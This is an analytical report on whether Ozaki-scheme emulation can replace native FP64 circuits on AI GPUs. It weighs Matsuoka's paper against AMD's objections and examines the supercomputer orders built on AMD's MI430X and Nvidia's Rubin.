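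This does not answer Matsuoka, who also wants FP64 accuracy, at least from the matrix work, and disputes only that it requires FP64 circuits. "In the short term" also leaves AMD free to change course later. AMD's better reply is the objection by Świrydowicz and colleagues that a GEMM rate does not show how fast other code runs. Matsuoka would have to show working matrix versions of such code to overcome it.

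Matsuoka calls native FP64 a coherent strategy and expects supercomputer centres to use both kinds of hardware for some time. He thinks its remaining advantages are convenience, since buyers don't need new FP8 routines, and support for the long tail of programs that nobody has adapted. This underrates the work of switching, because large simulation codes can contain hundreds of routines, and their owners would have to rewrite and revalidate many of them. Matsuoka expects AI tools to do much of the programming, which is plausible for repetitive routines, but scientists would still have to check the results.

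The Nvidia reviewers proposed a test for matrix-vector products. If conversion takes fewer than about seven instructions per modulus, emulation can match the B300's native double-precision circuits. Otherwise, these products should stay on the native circuits. Matsuoka has accepted the test and promised to publish the result either way.

He also reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, a programme for AI in science, has named Ozaki emulation as its fallback for FP64-accurate computing on AI hardware. This supports emulation as a backup but doesn't endorse removing FP64 circuits. Nvidia's Rubin still has them, with about 25 times the native FP64 performance of the B300.

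### How far a model can settle the question

If the conversion count and the integer speed are right, this kind of model shows that no improvement to the FP8 circuits will make emulated sparse products fast on the B300, because those circuits are not the bottleneck. Engineers can also use the model to decide which quantity to measure next. It cannot establish that a fast routine exists, because it assumes that conversion, multiplication and memory transfers overlap perfectly and that the pieces fit on the chip.

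Existing measurements suggest how large the gap may be. On the B200, the model's ceilings are 281 TFLOPS with INT8 and 122 with FP8. Matsuoka notes that tests by Uchino and colleagues reached about 138 with INT8 and up to 65 with FP8, roughly half the ceiling in each case. AMD's test on the GB300 reached 74 TFLOPS with 12 FP8 moduli, 55% of the model's 135. All of these tests used ordinary dense multiplication. The fused stencil and sparse routines are harder to write, and their speed on real hardware is unknown.

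Matsuoka has promised measurements in a Part 3, which his September revision described as still in preparation, with experiments to begin on a GB200 system at RIKEN. The plan includes timing several conversion routines, measuring the true integer speed and running the sparse-solver benchmark HPCG. HPCG would be the most useful of these for the dispute with AMD, because it depends on operations for which the model currently falls back on native FP64.

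The paper's revisions are a reason to wait for those results. In three months, its main ceiling for Rubin rose more than fourfold, its estimate for Fourier transforms became several times slower, and its gain for sparse products became a loss. Matsuoka documents these changes and has released scripts that recompute the published numbers. He also discloses that language models drafted and revised much of the text and did some of the analysis under his direction. Automated checks can catch inconsistent arithmetic but can miss a wrong assumption about the hardware.

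Both sides have an interest in the outcome. AMD wants to sell the MI430X. Matsuoka's paper is part of the project to build FugakuNEXT, Japan's next flagship supercomputer, which RIKEN is developing with Fujitsu and Nvidia. Two of the three inventors of Ozaki scheme II work at his centre, and he thanks Nvidia staff for reviewing the paper and helping to shape the planned experiments. A machine built around AI accelerators will be far more useful to Japanese scientists if emulation works well, so RIKEN has equally strong reasons to pursue emulation and to find out where it fails.

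## What supercomputer centres have ordered

Supercomputer centres order machines years before delivery, so several had to choose a chip before most measurements of emulation were published. Their orders are still useful evidence, because the staff know which programs their users run and can ask suppliers for confidential performance data. Four announced systems will use the MI430X, three of them in Europe.

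| System | Builder | Order announced | Published cost | Performance target | In service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery, Oak Ridge, US | HPE | October 2025 | about $1 billion, with Lux (press estimate) | above Frontier in every part | 2029 |
| Alice Recoque, near Paris | Eviden, now Bull | November 2025 | €354.8 million | over 1 exaflop on HPL | end of 2027 |
| Herder, Stuttgart | HPE | December 2023 | €115 million, with Hunter | over 7 times Hunter's peak | end of 2027 |
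| LUMI-AI, Kajaani, Finland | Bull | August 2026 | €387.8 million | 10 times LUMI in AI, almost 2 times in HPC | second half of 2027 |

### The four MI430X systems

Discovery will succeed Frontier, the first exascale supercomputer. The US Department of Energy selected it in a competitive procurement, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers*. The laboratory's planned uses for Discovery include safer and cheaper nuclear energy, digital models of patients and faster aircraft design. The laboratory emphasises AI in the announcement and does not mention FP64, whereas AMD promotes Discovery's "full native FP64 precision".

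Discovery's size is not public. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility confirms in *Discovery, the game-changing successor to Frontier, is coming!* that the system will use AMD's four-GPU node, but does not give the node's performance or the number of nodes. Its cost is also unclear. insideHPC's *HPE to Build AMD-Powered Exascale and AI Supercomputers for Oak Ridge* (2025) cites press estimates of $1 billion for Discovery and Lux together. Lux, an AI system with MI355X chips, entered the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers at number 14 in November, according to Roach's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026).

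Alice Recoque has the clearest FP64 target. The buyer is the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers together. EuroHPC JU's *Contract Signed for Alice Recoque, Europe's New Exascale Supercomputer* (2025) puts the cost of buying, delivering, installing and maintaining the machine at €354.8 million. GENCI, France's computing agency, puts the cost of the whole project at €554 million over five years of operation (*EuroHPC JU and the Jules Verne consortium selected Eviden*, 2025). The machine's stated uses include climate modelling, medical research, materials science and training large AI models.

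GENCI expects the 94 racks of MI430X GPUs to sustain more than one exaflop on HPL with less than 15 MW of power. At AMD's projected 190 TFLOPS per GPU, this would take about 5,260 GPUs, or 56 per rack. The target implies at least 67 billion operations per second per watt, slightly more than El Capitan's roughly 61 billion. If the contract makes meeting the target a condition of acceptance, as is common for supercomputers, the target is a firmer commitment than the projections on AMD's website.

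Herder will replace Hunter at the High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS), whose users include many engineers in universities and industry. According to heise online's *HLRS Supercomputer Herder to feature CPUs and GPUs from AMD*, Herder will have 1,488 MI430Xs and 372 EPYC processors. In *HLRS Announces Details of Herder Supercomputer*, HLRS director Michael Resch promises simulation at a precision and scale new to Stuttgart, and local capacity for training AI models.

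HPCwire's *HLRS Set to Introduce Supercomputer Hunter Followed by Exascale Powerhouse Herder* (2023) called Herder an exascale system. Herder will not reach exascale in FP64, because its 1,488 GPUs have a combined peak of about 0.43 exaflops at AMD's projected 288 TFLOPS each. HLRS promises more than seven times Hunter's peak of about 48 PFLOPS. This requires at least 226 TFLOPS per GPU, so Herder could meet its target even if the MI430X fell about a fifth short of AMD's projection.

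LUMI-AI will stand beside LUMI, an older AMD-based supercomputer in Finland. EuroHPC JU (2026) says in its contract announcement that the new system is mainly for startups and small companies, although other researchers will also have access. CSC, which will host LUMI-AI, expects it to have ten times LUMI's AI capacity but not quite twice its capability in conventional HPC (*Bull selected to deliver LUMI-AI supercomputer, powering next-generation AI workloads and beyond*). CSC says this is because new GPUs have improved far more in AI than in high-precision arithmetic.

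### Why the LUMI-AI contract gives no price per chip

EuroHPC signed the €387.8 million LUMI-AI contract with Bull on 31 August 2026. It covers purchase, delivery, installation and maintenance. EuroHPC pays half, and a consortium of six countries led by Finland pays the rest. Neither EuroHPC nor CSC gives the number of GPUs, and the price also has to cover processors, cooling, networking and storage.

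Dividing a contract's value by a rough estimate of its GPU count gives a misleading price per GPU. LUMI scored about 380 PFLOPS on HPL. If "nearly double" refers to that benchmark, LUMI-AI needs about 4,000 MI430Xs at AMD's projected speed, and the contract comes to about €97,000 per GPU. The same calculation gives about €67,000 for Alice Recoque, even though it uses the same chip and its price also includes a separate section of more than 100,000 CPU cores. The difference could come from storage, maintenance terms, component prices in 2026 or errors in the estimated GPU counts.

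The €115 million for Herder also paid for a second supercomputer, Hunter. Dividing the total by Herder's published count of 1,488 GPUs gives about €77,000 per GPU, which includes Hunter's cost. The total dates from 2023, and HLRS may have revised it since.

### Centres that chose Nvidia

Several centres with large simulation workloads chose Nvidia's Rubin generation instead. NVIDIA (2026) listed five such systems in June, in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers World-Class Supercomputers for Science*:

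| System | Centre | Builder | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doudna | NERSC, California | Dell | simulation, AI and analysis of experimental data |
| Blue Lion | Leibniz Supercomputing Centre, near Munich | HPE | astrophysics, environmental and life sciences |
| Mission | Los Alamos, New Mexico | HPE | national security |
| Vision | Los Alamos | HPE | open science, including materials and nuclear energy |
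| Veritas | Los Alamos | HPE | AI agents for scientific research |

Mission is the most awkward of these for AMD. AMD promotes the MI430X for national-security simulation, among other fields, but Los Alamos chose a platform whose GPUs have about a ninth of the MI430X's projected native FP64 rate.

Nvidia's June announcement promotes these machines with 5 PFLOPS of native FP64 in a rack of up to 144 GPUs, or about 35 TFLOPS per GPU, and does not mention emulation. Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (2025) gives the new machine's performance as more than ten times that of Perlmutter, the current machine at NERSC, which the lab runs, but a single multiple like this can hide very different gains in AI and simulation.

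Berkeley Lab rates Cech, NERSC's early-access system for Doudna, at 5.76 PFLOPS in FP64 and 1.44 exaflops in Nvidia's 4-bit format. Both figures match 144 GPUs of the older Blackwell generation, at 40 TFLOPS of native FP64 each. If Cech has that configuration, NERSC is quoting the native FP64 rate rather than the higher rate that emulation would give.

The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) does publish an emulated rate for its new machine, Horizon, which has 4,000 Blackwell GPUs and opened to early users on 17 November 2026. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) lists 160 PFLOPS from the FP64 units and, separately, about 288 PFLOPS for "DGEMM using Ozaki method". The emulated rate is 1.8 times the native one. It equals 72 TFLOPS per GPU, about half of what Nvidia reported for the GB200 in November. TACC is therefore cautious about the speed, and it correctly limits the claim to matrix multiplication.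 Horizon also has 4,752 nodes without GPUs, which together add about 62 PFLOPS of FP64 for programs that run on CPUs.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), from TACC and the Pittsburgh Computing Center, had tested the method on a real program by emulating the matrix products in MuST. They found that accuracy depended on the mathematical problem as well as the number of bits, so they made the precision adjustable.

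Buyers who want native FP64 have options besides AMD and Nvidia. A participant in the online discussion *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC* points to NextSilicon, whose Maverick-2 accelerator is in the Spectra supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories.

### The Department of Energy and emulation

The US Department of Energy funds Discovery as well as Doudna and the Los Alamos machines. On 28 October 2025, one day after the Discovery announcement, NVIDIA (2025) announced seven new systems for two other department laboratories, Argonne and Los Alamos. The department is buying from both AMD and NVIDIA, which limits its dependence on either and gives its scientists access to both kinds of hardware.

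The US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission, which aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade, has not settled the dispute over emulated double precision. In *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community*, Darío Gil, the mission's director, describes AI and quantum computing as accelerating the department's "high-precision" computing, but does not say how the hardware should achieve that precision. In June 2026 he called for AI supercomputers that "complement" the existing high-precision simulation systems, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

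These remarks suggest that Gil wants to keep high-precision simulation, but they are compatible with either native or emulated FP64 and don't confirm Matsuoka's report that the mission has named Ozaki emulation as its fallback. AMD presents Discovery as a Genesis Mission system with native FP64. A department that buys such a machine still sees a use for FP64 circuits, whatever it thinks of emulation as a backup.

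The department's technical staff treat the matter as open. Argonne National Laboratory's *ATPESC MP Landscape* (2026), a set of training slides, gives scientists three options for existing FP64 programs. The first is to keep the program as it is, which carries the lowest development risk but may leave performance unused. The second is to lower the precision of suitable parts, which the slides describe as "often best first step". The third is to redesign the program, which includes using emulation and, according to the slides, requires expertise in algorithms. That is too pessimistic for programs like MuST, which can redirect their matrix products automatically, but it fits the stencils and sparse solvers that Matsuoka wants to rewrite.

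### How much the orders show

Most of the MI430X orders are weak evidence about emulation because bidding had closed or contracts had been signed before Nvidia released emulated DGEMM in October 2025. The deadline for Discovery bids had passed about a year earlier, according to heise online's *Supercomputers*. Bidders for Alice Recoque had submitted their final offers in September, according to slides from a meeting of ORAP (2025), a French supercomputing forum. HLRS had signed with HPE in December 2023, according to its *University of Stuttgart and Hewlett Packard Enterprise to Build Exascale Supercomputer* (2023), although it announced the choice of chips later.

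LUMI-AI is the only one of the four whose buyer signed after researchers and vendors had published substantial tests of emulation. But it also has the strongest emphasis on AI, and AMD published its own study of emulation only in November, more than two months after the contract.

The centres have mostly chosen the GPU maker they already use. Frontier, Hunter and LUMI all use AMD GPUs, while Perlmutter uses Nvidia's. Moving a large simulation code to another company's GPUs can take years, so a centre has good reason to stay with its supplier even if a rival chip has somewhat better specifications.

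Philippe Lavocat, who heads GENCI, said that sovereignty was a main request from EuroHPC and the French government, according to Reuters' *France's Eviden to build new supercomputer with AMD in European AI push* (2025). This helps explain the choice of Eviden, a French company with its own network technology, and of CPUs from the European designer SiPearl. The French state has since taken Bull, Eviden's supercomputer business, out of the Atos group, and LUMI-AI is its largest order to date, according to Marchandon, in *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*. Sovereignty does not explain the choice of GPU, because AMD and Nvidia are both American and Bull builds systems with either company's chips.

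A centre can also buy Rubin without trusting emulation. Price, software or AI performance can easily outweigh the MI430X's small advantage if memory bandwidth limits most of the centre's programs. Orders for either chip are therefore weak evidence in the dispute over emulation.

The centres' choice between AMD's own chips is more informative, because all four want AI capacity yet chose the MI430X over the MI455X, which is much faster at AI. That is a considerable sacrifice for LUMI-AI in particular. The obvious reason is that the MI455X has too little native FP64 for their simulation users. This supports AMD's view that simulation centres need more native FP64 than an AI chip provides, but it isn't evidence that they need 288 TFLOPS rather than Rubin's 33.

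These orders are small compared with AMD's AI business. By the estimates above, the three European systems need about 10,700 MI430Xs, roughly a fifth of the 50,000 AI chips in Oracle's order alone. Discovery could add thousands more. Whether AMD designs a successor with as much native FP64 will probably depend on further orders from public laboratories.

### When the first systems should run

AMD plans to ship the MI430X in the first half of 2027, and Alice Recoque will probably be the first large system to run it. In the ORAP slides, delivery starts in the second quarter of 2026 and the HPL run is in the second quarter of 2027. The first deliveries cannot have included production MI430Xs if AMD's schedule is right, and an HPL run by June would leave little time to install and test more than 5,000 GPUs. GENCI's *Alice Recoque* (2026) lists the machine as expected at the end of 2027.

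HPE is due to deliver Herder in the second half of 2027, and HLRS expects it to enter service by the end of that year. CSC plans to deploy LUMI-AI in the second half too. Independent results from large MI430X systems are therefore likely in late 2027, though an HPL score from France may come earlier.

HPE is to deliver Discovery in 2028, and AMD told heise online that it will go into operation in 2029. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility has already selected nine research projects whose developers will adapt their programs to the machine before it arrives. It chose the projects for their scientific value and usefulness to other researchers, so their results should be more informative than an HPL score.
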